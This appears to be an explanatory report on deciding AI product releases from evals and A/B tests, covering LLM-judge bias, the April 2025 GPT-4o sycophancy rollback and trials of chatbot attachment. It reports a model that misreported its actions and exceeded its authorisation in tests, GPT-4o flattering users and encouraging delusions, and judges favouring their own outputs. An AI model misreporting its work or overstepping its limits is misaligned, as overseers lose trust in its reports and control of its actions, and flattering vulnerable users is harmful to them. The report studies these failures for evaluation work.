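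Cunningham and colleagues' earlier workshop on content ranking considered outcomes closer to users' welfare. Participants from seven platforms reported that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction, wellbeing or political polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. A short test that finds no change in wellbeing is therefore weak evidence either way, and a small effect could still matter across hundreds of millions of people. Specific experiences are easier to measure. For instance, ranking changes can alter the share of users who report harassment, and a platform can ask users about harassment directly instead of inferring it from how long they stay.

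## A rule for releasing AI product changes on evals alone

Even a two-week experiment takes up user traffic, which is limited. A team that builds an AI agent can rewrite a prompt in an hour and run an eval the same day, so it often has more candidate changes than it can test on users. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proposes a rule for when such a team may skip the A/B test. The team ships some changes on the eval result alone, drops others on the same basis, and sends the rest to an A/B test.

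### Four kinds of validity

Teams usually defend an eval by showing that its grader is accurate. The grader is often a language model, known as an LLM judge, and the team checks how often it agrees with human experts. Schultzberg separates the claim that the grader is accurate from three others people make when they call an eval valid.

| Kind of validity | What it concerns | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
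| Output-level | Single answers | The judge agrees with human graders |
| Cross-system | Whole models | The eval ranks models as people do |
| Unit-level | Users within one experiment | Surrogate and outcome data for the same users |
| Trial-level | Changes to the product | Effects on the eval and on users, for many past changes |

A release decision is about a change, so the team needs trial-level evidence. Only this evidence shows what happened to users when earlier changes moved the eval by a given amount. A judge that agrees with human experts on every answer can establish that the new answers are better by the experts' standard, but not that more customers will have their problem solved. Cross-system evidence mostly compares models that differ greatly in ability, while a typical release is a small change to one system. A team cannot check unit-level validity (the Prentice condition)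 here, because the eval scores answers to stored tasks and the online metric is measured on users.

### Deriving the rule

Let $\tau_S$ be a change's true effect on the eval, and $\tau_Y$ its true effect on the online outcome, meaning the effect that a large enough A/B test would find. The team knows neither. It observes only $X = \tau_S + \text{noise}$, because the eval has a finite number of tasks. Shipping is a mistake if $\tau_Y \le 0$ and killing is a mistake if $\tau_Y > 0$. The team chooses the largest risk α that it will accept, then ships only when

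$$P(\tau_Y \le 0 \mid X = x) \le \alpha,$$

kills only when $P(\tau_Y > 0 \mid X = x) \le \alpha$, and otherwise runs an A/B test.

These probabilities have to come from past changes, which requires two assumptions. The new change must belong to the same population as the old ones, which is comparability again. Schultzberg also assumes, as a working model, that the true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution across changes. Write $\mu_S$ and $\mu_Y$ for the average effects, $V_S$ and $V_Y$ for their variances, $C$ for their covariance (which he takes to be positive), and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the eval's noise. Given an eval result $x$, the online effect is then normal with mean and variance

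$$m(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{C}{V_S+\sigma^2}\,(x-\mu_S), \qquad v = V_Y - \frac{C^2}{V_S+\sigma^2}.$$

The prediction starts from the average past effect and moves up or down depending on how unusual the eval result is. A noisier eval flattens the slope and leaves more uncertainty. The risk of a shipping mistake falls as $x$ rises, and it equals α where $m(x) = z\sqrt{v}$, with $z$ about 1.28 for a 10 percent risk. Solving for $x$ gives the two thresholds:

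$$x_{\text{ship}} = \mu_S + (z\sqrt{v}-\mu_Y)\frac{V_S+\sigma^2}{C}, \qquad x_{\text{kill}} = \mu_S + (-z\sqrt{v}-\mu_Y)\frac{V_S+\sigma^2}{C}.$$

If the eval predicts almost nothing, $C$ is close to zero and no change can reach the thresholds, so every change goes to an A/B test unless it belongs to a class so reliably good that the average change in it would meet the risk target without any eval.

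### The support agent

In Schultzberg's customer-support example, the online outcome is the resolution rate, the share of problems solved without a hand-off to a human or a repeat contact within seven days. Past changes raised the eval score by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a variance of 4, and the resolution rate by 0.05 points, with a variance of 0.09. The true R² between the two effects is 0.6, so their covariance is $C = \sqrt{0.6 \times 4 \times 0.09} \approx 0.465$. The eval has a standard error of one point.

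The slope is therefore 0.465/5 = 0.093, and $v$ = 0.09 − 0.216/5 = 0.0468. At 10 percent risk, $z\sqrt{v}$ is 0.277, and the thresholds are

$$0.5 + \frac{0.277-0.05}{0.093} \approx 2.94, \qquad 0.5 + \frac{-0.277-0.05}{0.093} \approx -3.02.$$

A prompt that scores 2 points better on the eval still has a 19 percent chance of not improving the resolution rate, so the team runs an A/B test. If the prompt scores 4 points better, that chance is 4 percent, and the team can ship it on the eval alone.

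Under this rule, 14 percent of changes ship and 6 percent are rejected without a test. About 43 percent of all changes in the example fail to raise the resolution rate, compared with 5 percent of those that ship. The 10 percent limit applies right at the threshold, and the risk is lower above it. Shipped changes raise the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average.

The saving depends heavily on the strength of the relationship:

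| True R² | Shipping threshold (points) | Shipped untested | Killed untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% |

Even with an eval that has an R² of 0.9, better than most of the medical surrogates described earlier, developers still have to test more than half of the changes on users.

### Noise in the launch records

A real team would not know that the R² was 0.6. It would have a log of perhaps 200 past changes, each with an estimated effect on the eval and an estimated effect from an A/B test. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, they leave the covariance alone on average but inflate both variances. In the example, eval noise raises the first variance from 4 to 5. The A/B tests have a standard error of 0.3 points, which doubles the second from 0.09 to 0.18. The R² in the log is then

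$$\frac{0.216}{5 \times 0.18} = 0.24.$$

A team that saw that figure could easily discard a good eval. The team can correct the figure by subtracting the noise variances, which it knows from its reported standard errors: 0.216/((5 − 1) × (0.18 − 0.09)) = 0.6.

The correction works well on average but is less reliable for a single log. Schultzberg simulated logs of 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation. Uncorrected estimates of R² averaged 0.13, and corrected ones averaged 0.53 with a typical error of 0.17. When he set thresholds from estimated values and aimed for a 5 percent risk, about 3 percent of shipped changes were mistakes on average. But the rate exceeded 5 percent for 13 percent of logs with 200 changes and 20 percent of logs with 100.

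The errors in the eval and the A/B test also have to be unrelated. If a team runs its eval on the same sessions that the A/B test measures, the same chance variation enters both estimates, as it did when platforms compared early and late results from the same users. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the true R² of 0.6 looks like 0.98, and the team ships too many changes. The estimate can also be misleading if the log contains only changes that passed an earlier offline check. The eval effects may then vary less than the noise being subtracted, and the corrected R² can come out as 1.

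### When the judge's errors differ between versions

Subtracting noise doesn't remove an LLM judge's systematic mistakes. A judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers it fails. If sensitivity is 90 percent and specificity is 95 percent on both versions, every eval effect shrinks to 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85 of its true size. This does no harm, because the direction of each effect and the R² stay the same.

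But suppose the new version phrases its answers differently and the judge passes only 87 percent of its correct ones. Out of 10,000 answers from each version:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 6,300 | 6,500 |
| Correct answers that the judge passes | 5,670 | 5,655 |
| Incorrect answers that the judge passes | 185 | 175 |
| All passes | 5,855 | 5,830 |

The new version is 2.0 percentage points better, but it scores 0.25 points worse on the eval. Adding tasks does not correct this error, because it only brings the estimate closer to −0.25. In a similar example with a true gain of 1.6 points, the new version would score worse than the old one 58 percent of the time with 1,000 tasks per version, and about 99 percent of the time with 100,000.

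Errors of this kind occur in practice and can be much larger. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it scored 12.7 and 11.5 points lower under two LLM judges, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

Judges also tend to be lenient towards their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to pass it if they had written it. On a medical benchmark, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. In another medical comparison, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked answers from their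 own model family 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. A company that switches its product to a model from the judge's family may therefore see scores rise without any real improvement.

An automatic scorer with good overall accuracy can still be unreliable for comparisons. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied a scorer that looked for made-up facts and had an F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, of 0.916 out of 1. Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 percent across six kinds of prompt. One apparent difference between prompts fell from 9.3 points to 2.3 when another language model relabelled the same answers. The reference labels also came from a model, so this is stronger evidence of disagreement between graders than of error by the scorer.

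The remedy is for people to label a sample of answers from both versions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such labels to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and from them the true share of correct answers:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

For the new version this gives (0.583 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.87 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.65, which is correct. In Fiedler's biology test, labelling answers from only one version to save money and using the result for both made the error worse, moving the estimates to −33.0 and −21.8 points. Separate labels are expensive, because people would have to identify about 1,800 correct answers from each version to detect a three-point difference in sensitivity with reasonable reliability. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three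 points between versions, an observed effect of −0.25 is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2.

### Losing sight of the outcome

Every change in a team's log has an A/B result before the team adopts the rule, but afterwards only changes in the middle region get one. In the support-agent example, the team would run experiments only on changes with eval results between −3.0 and +2.9 points, and would not learn how the others affected customers. If large eval gains stopped helping customers, the results of the remaining A/B tests could stay the same. Schultzberg proves that data from those tests are compatible with any failure rate among shipped changes, from 0 to 100 percent.

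A likely cause of such a break is that the team learns to raise the eval score without making the agent more useful. Schultzberg simulated this by making true eval gains beyond 2 points reduce the benefit to customers. The team still shipped about 19 of every 150 changes, but 31 percent of the shipped changes failed to help, against the promised maximum of 10 percent. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the break in 1.7 percent of runs.

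His solution is to run A/B tests on a random share of the changes that would otherwise ship untested. These audits show whether shipped changes still bring the average gain that the model predicts (0.38 points here). When the simulated team audited 40 percent of its shipped changes, it detected the break in 96 percent of runs, typically after three or four rounds of releases. Harmful releases fell from 59 to 23 per run. Audits don't delay releases, because the team can run them while it rolls out the change to most users, but they do use some of the traffic that the rule was meant to save.

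### Trials on real changes

Schultzberg tried the full procedure on headlines from Upworthy, a US website famous for its clickable style. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains 32,487 of the site's experiments, which showed visitors different headlines and images for the same article and counted clicks. Schultzberg took the part of the archive set aside for exploration and removed tests from a period of faulty randomisation and those with too few views, which left 183 headline changes. An LLM judge rated each headline on how clearly it described what readers would get, without holding back the point to force a click.

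The corrected R² was 0.023. Noise doesn't explain the low value, since both effects were measured fairly precisely and the correction was small. The shipping threshold was 134 points, but the largest possible gain was 100, so no change could ship on evals alone and all 183 went to an A/B test.

Shipping nothing is the right result when an eval doesn't predict the outcome, but the mismatch here made this an easy test. The eval rewarded headlines that revealed the point, while readers often click on headlines that withhold it. A weak relationship was to be expected, and it is little evidence about evals designed to match their outcome. Because nothing shipped, the trial also couldn't check whether the rule keeps mistakes to at most 10 percent of shipped changes. Simulations suggest that it does, but there is no evidence yet from real releases.

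Meta has better evidence that an eval can predict A/B results for a chatbot. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours, ran it on stored conversations, and compared the scores with seven-day engagement in live experiments. In the first batch, 22 comparisons were between models of different capability tiers, and the raw score predicted the wrong direction in all 22. Before the experiments, Meta had fixed a formula that combined the score with the tier and two other features, and this formula predicted the right direction in all 22. Over two batches the formula made 109 firm predictions and none had the wrong sign, though 29 of the experiments' results were inconclusive. If the predictions were independent, the rule of three implies that the rate of wrong signs could still be as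 high as about 3 percent. The predictions came from only 13 experiments, so the true limit is probably much higher.

Most of the formula's improvement over the raw score came from taking the model's tier into account. Most of the decisions that the formula is meant to inform at Meta are between models of the same tier, and there it was not clearly better than the raw score. Li and colleagues recommend using the formula to choose which candidates to test, and still require an experiment before launch.

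*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation between eval gains and customer satisfaction at the bank Nubank, and concludes that evals reliably predict results in production. But the evidence comes from about ten variants of one agent, all compared with the same much weaker predecessor, and the team had already used the eval to exclude unpromising variants. The correlation shows that large improvements over an old system appear in both measures, but not whether evals can predict the effect of the next small change to the current agent, which is what a team deciding on that change needs to know.

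### Where the guarantee fails

The main practical difficulty is deciding which past changes are comparable. Suppose eval scores don't predict outcomes among prompt changes or among model swaps, but model swaps tend to raise both scores and outcomes more than prompt changes do. Pooling the two groups will then show a correlation that exists in neither. In Schultzberg's example, two groups that each have an R² of 0 produce a pooled R² of 0.81. In a less extreme simulation, one group had an R² of 0.72 and the other 0.02. A rule fitted to both groups with a target risk of 5 percent was wrong about 10.6 percent of the changes it shipped from the group with the lower R².

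Schultzberg advises defining classes of change in advance and never pooling them. But narrower classes contain fewer past changes, and his simulations show that the thresholds are unreliable even with 100 past changes. His ten classes of Upworthy headline had between 9 and 27 changes each, too few to establish anything. Only companies that run many similar experiments could keep the classes separate and still have enough past changes in each.

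Assuming a normal model matters less than one might expect when effects are skewed or have more extreme values than the model allows, but the model fails badly when the class of changes contains a hidden subgroup. In one simulation, the link between eval and outcome was weak and shifted for a fifth of the changes. The estimated R² was close to the true value, but 26 percent of shipped changes were mistakes, well above the 10 percent limit. Checks on known classes could miss such a subgroup, so a team might find it only through audits.

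The rule also limits how often a change fails on one chosen outcome, but not how much damage it does or how often it harms other outcomes. Spotify's teams roll back about 42 percent of launched experiments because of regressions in secondary measures such as crash rates, session length or retention. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* says no eval had flagged those regressions, so a team that skipped the experiment would have to find them some other way. The article recommends using evals to choose what to test and then running the experiment, citing earlier work that Schultzberg co-wrote.

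### From the A/B result to the long run

Even when it works perfectly, the rule predicts only what an A/B test would have found. The support agent's test measures whether problems stay solved for seven days, and Meta's measures a week of engagement, which Li and colleagues say is not a measure of users' welfare. Using these results to predict effects after a year relies on a second surrogate, which can also fail. Facebook's weaker quality ranking, for example, raised activity for a month but lowered it after two years.

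An eval can be a poor guide to long-run effects even if it predicts A/B results well and A/B results predict long-run effects well. Suppose effects on the eval explain 60 percent of the variation in A/B results, and A/B results explain 60 percent of the variation in effects after a year. If the eval is related to the one-year effects only through the A/B results, it explains 36 percent of their variation. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 4 to 100 percent. If both 60 percent figures were 40 percent instead, the correlation between the eval and one-year effects could be anywhere from −0.2 to 1, so even its sign would be uncertain.

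Past data cannot settle this for a new kind of change. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which studies language models as stand-ins for human participants, says that historical checks can show an assumption is false but cannot confirm that it will hold for a truly novel treatment. For familiar changes, a company could use the one-year effect in Schultzberg's formula instead of the A/B result. But it would need one-year results for a hundred or more comparable changes, and even the largest platforms run few experiments that long.

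## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good test results and a withdrawal within days

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, after favourable results in evaluations and an A/B test. Three days after completing the release, it began to withdraw the update because the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a behaviour known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also reinforced users' anger and doubts and encouraged them to act impulsively.

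### From training to release

OpenAI had already released several updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers test many small adjustments separately, combine them and evaluate the resulting model. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed the model's memory of users and added more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Engineers could not have found this combined effect by testing the changes one at a time.

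The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review:

| Step | What OpenAI examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evals | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evals | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
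| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Favourable |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give more detail on the last two steps in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best eval scores. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly.

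The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted absurd examples of flattery, such as a ChatGPT response that described a "soggy cereal cafe" as having potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about a day.

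### Approval as a surrogate for benefit

OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its launch process, although the problem was well known. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes earlier research in which Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, and Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants for similar behaviour. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI was studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but did not use that research in its release decisions.

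The A/B test could not fill this gap, because it measured approval, which OpenAI treated as a sign of benefit. This is often reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also approve of flattery. Suppose users approve of 70 percent of frank answers and 80 percent of flattering ones, and the flattering ones are no more helpful. A new version that raises the share of flattering answers from 10 to 40 percent will raise approval from 71 to 74 percent without being any more helpful. A larger A/B test would measure the three-point gain more precisely but would not show why approval rose.

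Training on approval makes this worse because it reinforces whatever earns a thumbs-up. OpenAI then judged the updated model by the thumbs ratings, preferences and return visits of another group of users. Testing on new people guards against a model that has learned the quirks of particular raters, but not against one that has learned to flatter, since most people like praise. The A/B test was therefore likely to favour the update whether or not it helped users. Choosing the most popular of several candidates strengthened this effect.

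This dependence on approval began before the April update. According to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with flattery that people tire of. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and some people remained devoted to GPT-4o for months while others came to harm in conversations with it.

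Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting evals and A/B tests overrule the hands-on testers. The testers were right this time, but one success is little evidence of how reliable such impressions are. To find out, OpenAI would need to count how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine. Even without that count, it could have delayed the launch to write an eval for what bothered them, rather than writing one after the rollback.

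### What is known about harm to users

The withdrawn version, HH, was in wide use for less than a week, and neither OpenAI nor the Times reports what later happened to the people who used it. Most of the evidence of harm concerns ChatGPT over a longer period. The version that OpenAI restored, a late March update known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG could show only whether HH was worse than a version that was already sycophantic.

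Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In some conversations the chatbot plainly encouraged false beliefs, for instance by telling an accountant that he lived in a computer simulation. But case reports cannot show how many of these crises would have happened without the chatbot, or how many resulted from sycophancy.

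Plaintiffs suing OpenAI make stronger claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, sued the company that August and blame it for his death. PolitiFact reports that seven other parties sued in November over suicides and other mental health emergencies, and a California judge later consolidated 13 cases. The plaintiffs' claims about causation are allegations. The late-April update cannot explain Adam's death, because OpenAI released it after he died.

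OpenAI later estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimated that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15 percent show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though these groups overlap. Based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, Platformer put the numbers at 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

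OpenAI warned that these estimates could change materially, because a detector for something so rare also flags many healthy people. The estimates also describe the users, not the chatbot's effect on them. Measuring that effect requires a comparison group, as in the trials that followed chatbot users for weeks. The estimates do show why the A/B test revealed so little about this kind of harm, because a problem confined to one user in 1,400 hardly changes an average rating.

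### Whether the changes worked

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised sycophancy evaluations and, for some releases, an earlier "alpha" phase in which volunteers would give direct feedback. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

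Sycophancy fell when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the model, gives its main version a sycophancy score of 0.052, against 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of grader produced both the reward and the results, any flattery it failed to detect would go unpenalized in training and uncounted in the results. This repeats part of the April mistake, although with a better signal, so tests by outsiders are important.

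Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a user drawn to conspiracies, grandiose ideas or pseudoscience. For half of them, research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT's chat interface. In those conversations, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, including flattery, escalation and support for delusions. But GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely challenged the user.

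The other conversations used the API, which software uses to reach a model and researchers use to run most evals. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly there as in the chat interface, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better. A study that used only the API would have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 for ordinary users.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took real conversations from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm, and had several models answer the same messages. GPT-4o supported or encouraged delusions in 50 percent of its replies, compared with 32 percent for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 16 percent for the newer GPT-5.4. Sycophancy rose from about 21 percent in GPT-4 Turbo to 36 percent in GPT-4o, then fell back to about 21 percent in GPT-5.4.

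When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, the share of responses that failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30 to 41 percent. They tested through the API and used an OpenAI model as the grader, which may have graded other OpenAI models too leniently. The change since GPT-4o is in the same direction as in the hand-run conversations, but its size is less certain.

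There is also evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop a launch. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026, shortly before its planned release. The model had misreported its actions in some tests and gone beyond what it was authorised to do. Sycophancy would be a harder test of the new policy, because OpenAI would have to reject a version that its users prefer.

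OpenAI made a more ambiguous decision earlier that year. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, reports a significant decline on a test that simulates long conversations about self-harm. The share of replies that broke OpenAI's safety policy rose from 3.3 percent in the June version to 9.9 percent. OpenAI launched the model anyway because a live experiment had shown no increase in undesirable replies.

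This was better evidence than OpenAI had in April 2025, because the experiment measured unsafe replies instead of approval. The test was also deliberately difficult, and the new model still scored better than every version listed before June. But OpenAI does not say how large the experiment was. By its 2025 estimate, a group of 100,000 users would include only about 150 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, too few to reliably detect even a tripling of a failure that occurs in one such conversation in a hundred. OpenAI said it would investigate why the two results differed, as it had said of a similar discrepancy in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* in May 2026.

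The commercial incentive also remains. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

### What a quick rollback can repair

OpenAI argues that no set of evals will catch everything, and that real use helps it find subtle problems such as changes in tone. The April episode partly supports this. Public use revealed within two days a fault that weeks of preparation had missed, and OpenAI could restore the old version in about a day. But the people in the small A/B test had received the same flattering answers, so OpenAI could have found the fault there, with far fewer people exposed, by reading a sample of conversations for sycophancy or inviting comments.

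A rollback works best against harms that users notice and complain about, and it cannot undo what someone has already done on the chatbot's advice. People who are losing touch with reality may praise the chatbot instead of complaining. In March 2025, before the update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Such users would have counted as successes in ratings and return visits. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

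A model also becomes harder to withdraw as people grow attached to it. When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers. Some said GPT-4o had helped them greatly, and one man credited it with talking him out of suicide. In October, Altman said that some users loved the model and that it was harming others. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, partly because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to people briefed on the decision. This was six months after the first attempt, whereas OpenAI had withdrawn the April update in about a day.

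## Trials that followed chatbot users for weeks

The A/B test for OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o measured how much people liked the new version in its first days. Since then, researchers have run randomised trials in which people talk to a chatbot repeatedly over several weeks. These trials can show whether users' first impressions predict the effects of sustained use.

### What one session shows

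Researchers can easily measure how people feel right after a conversation. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people who discussed emotional topics with a chatbot were happier afterwards than people who wrote about the same topics in a journal.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether the effects of a single chatbot session last. A representative sample of 2,302 UK residents each spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o. Eight groups received advice about their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in how cautious and concrete the chatbot was instructed to be and in whether it had personal details about them. A ninth group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone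 about their wellbeing and whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

Receiving advice briefly lowered wellbeing, but at the follow-up the advised groups fared no better or worse than the hobby group. A deployment gate based on mood after the session would have classified the advice as harmful. The journaling study found an immediate benefit, but it used a different comparison group. Talking through a problem may feel better than writing about it alone and worse than chatting about a hobby.

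Of the advised participants, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5 percent of the hobby group, whose chatbot gave much less advice. The higher figure therefore partly reflects how readily people say yes to such a question. Among those with the most severe problems, 62 percent still reported acting on the chatbot's advice, so bad advice could do serious harm. The trial could not measure that harm because a filter replaced any reply it flagged as potentially harmful. Without the filter, about 1 percent of participants would have seen at least one such reply.

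### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, during which they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, randomly assigned participants to text or voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

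According to the first version of the report, published in March 2025, participants were on average less lonely at the end of the study, and those who used the chatbot longer each day fared worse. Newspapers reported both findings widely. The updated report finds no significant effects of the assigned conditions on the measured outcomes, but it still finds a link between heavier use and worse outcomes.

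Neither of the original findings shows how chatbots affect people. Everyone in the trial used one, so there was no comparison group to show how much loneliness would have changed without it. Participants also chose how much to use the chatbot. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start does not rule this out. OpenAI described the link as a correlation, and reported that people who attach easily to others, or who saw the chatbot as a friend, were more likely to experience negative effects. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

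Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the amount of use. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), one group had to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while the other used AI as usual. Researchers can also compare everyone who was offered the chatbot with everyone who was not, however much they used it. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) did this in a six-week trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish. This comparison is fair, but it understates the effect on regular users if many people barely open the app.

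### Liking and attachment move apart

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the AI Security Institute's month-long trial, which varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. For example, the chatbot might joke, simulate emotion, claim to have had experiences of its own or show interest in the friendship. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that produces this behaviour, and added or subtracted a fixed amount of it while the model wrote. This gave them five versions of Llama 3.1, from very cold to very warm, which participants could not easily talk out of character.

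The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to these versions and asked them to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. The early gap was in the same direction as the later one but nearly three times as large. The two kinds of chatbot scored about the same on helpfulness throughout.

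Signs of attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with a relationship-seeking chatbot were 6 points sadder when conversations ended. At the end of the study, their wish for future AI companionship was also 5.8 points stronger. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and the warmth of their chatbot had no detectable effect on that wish a month later, so a single session could not have revealed this change. Kirk and colleagues describe the change as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction research. However, sadness at parting rose mostly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, so the rise may partly reflect the end of the study.

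A company that tracked user ratings would see the appeal of warmth shrink, while return visits could stay steady because people had become attached. Users liked a moderately warm version best and also became most attached to it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that level of warmth.

To look for dependence in individuals, the researchers sorted participants by whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23 percent of participants, but about a quarter would show this pattern by chance if both trends were pure noise. Comparing chatbot versions is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people given a relationship-seeking chatbot than among those given a relationship-avoiding one, or one additional person in every 23. When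 the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed personal matters, the difference was one additional person in every 11.

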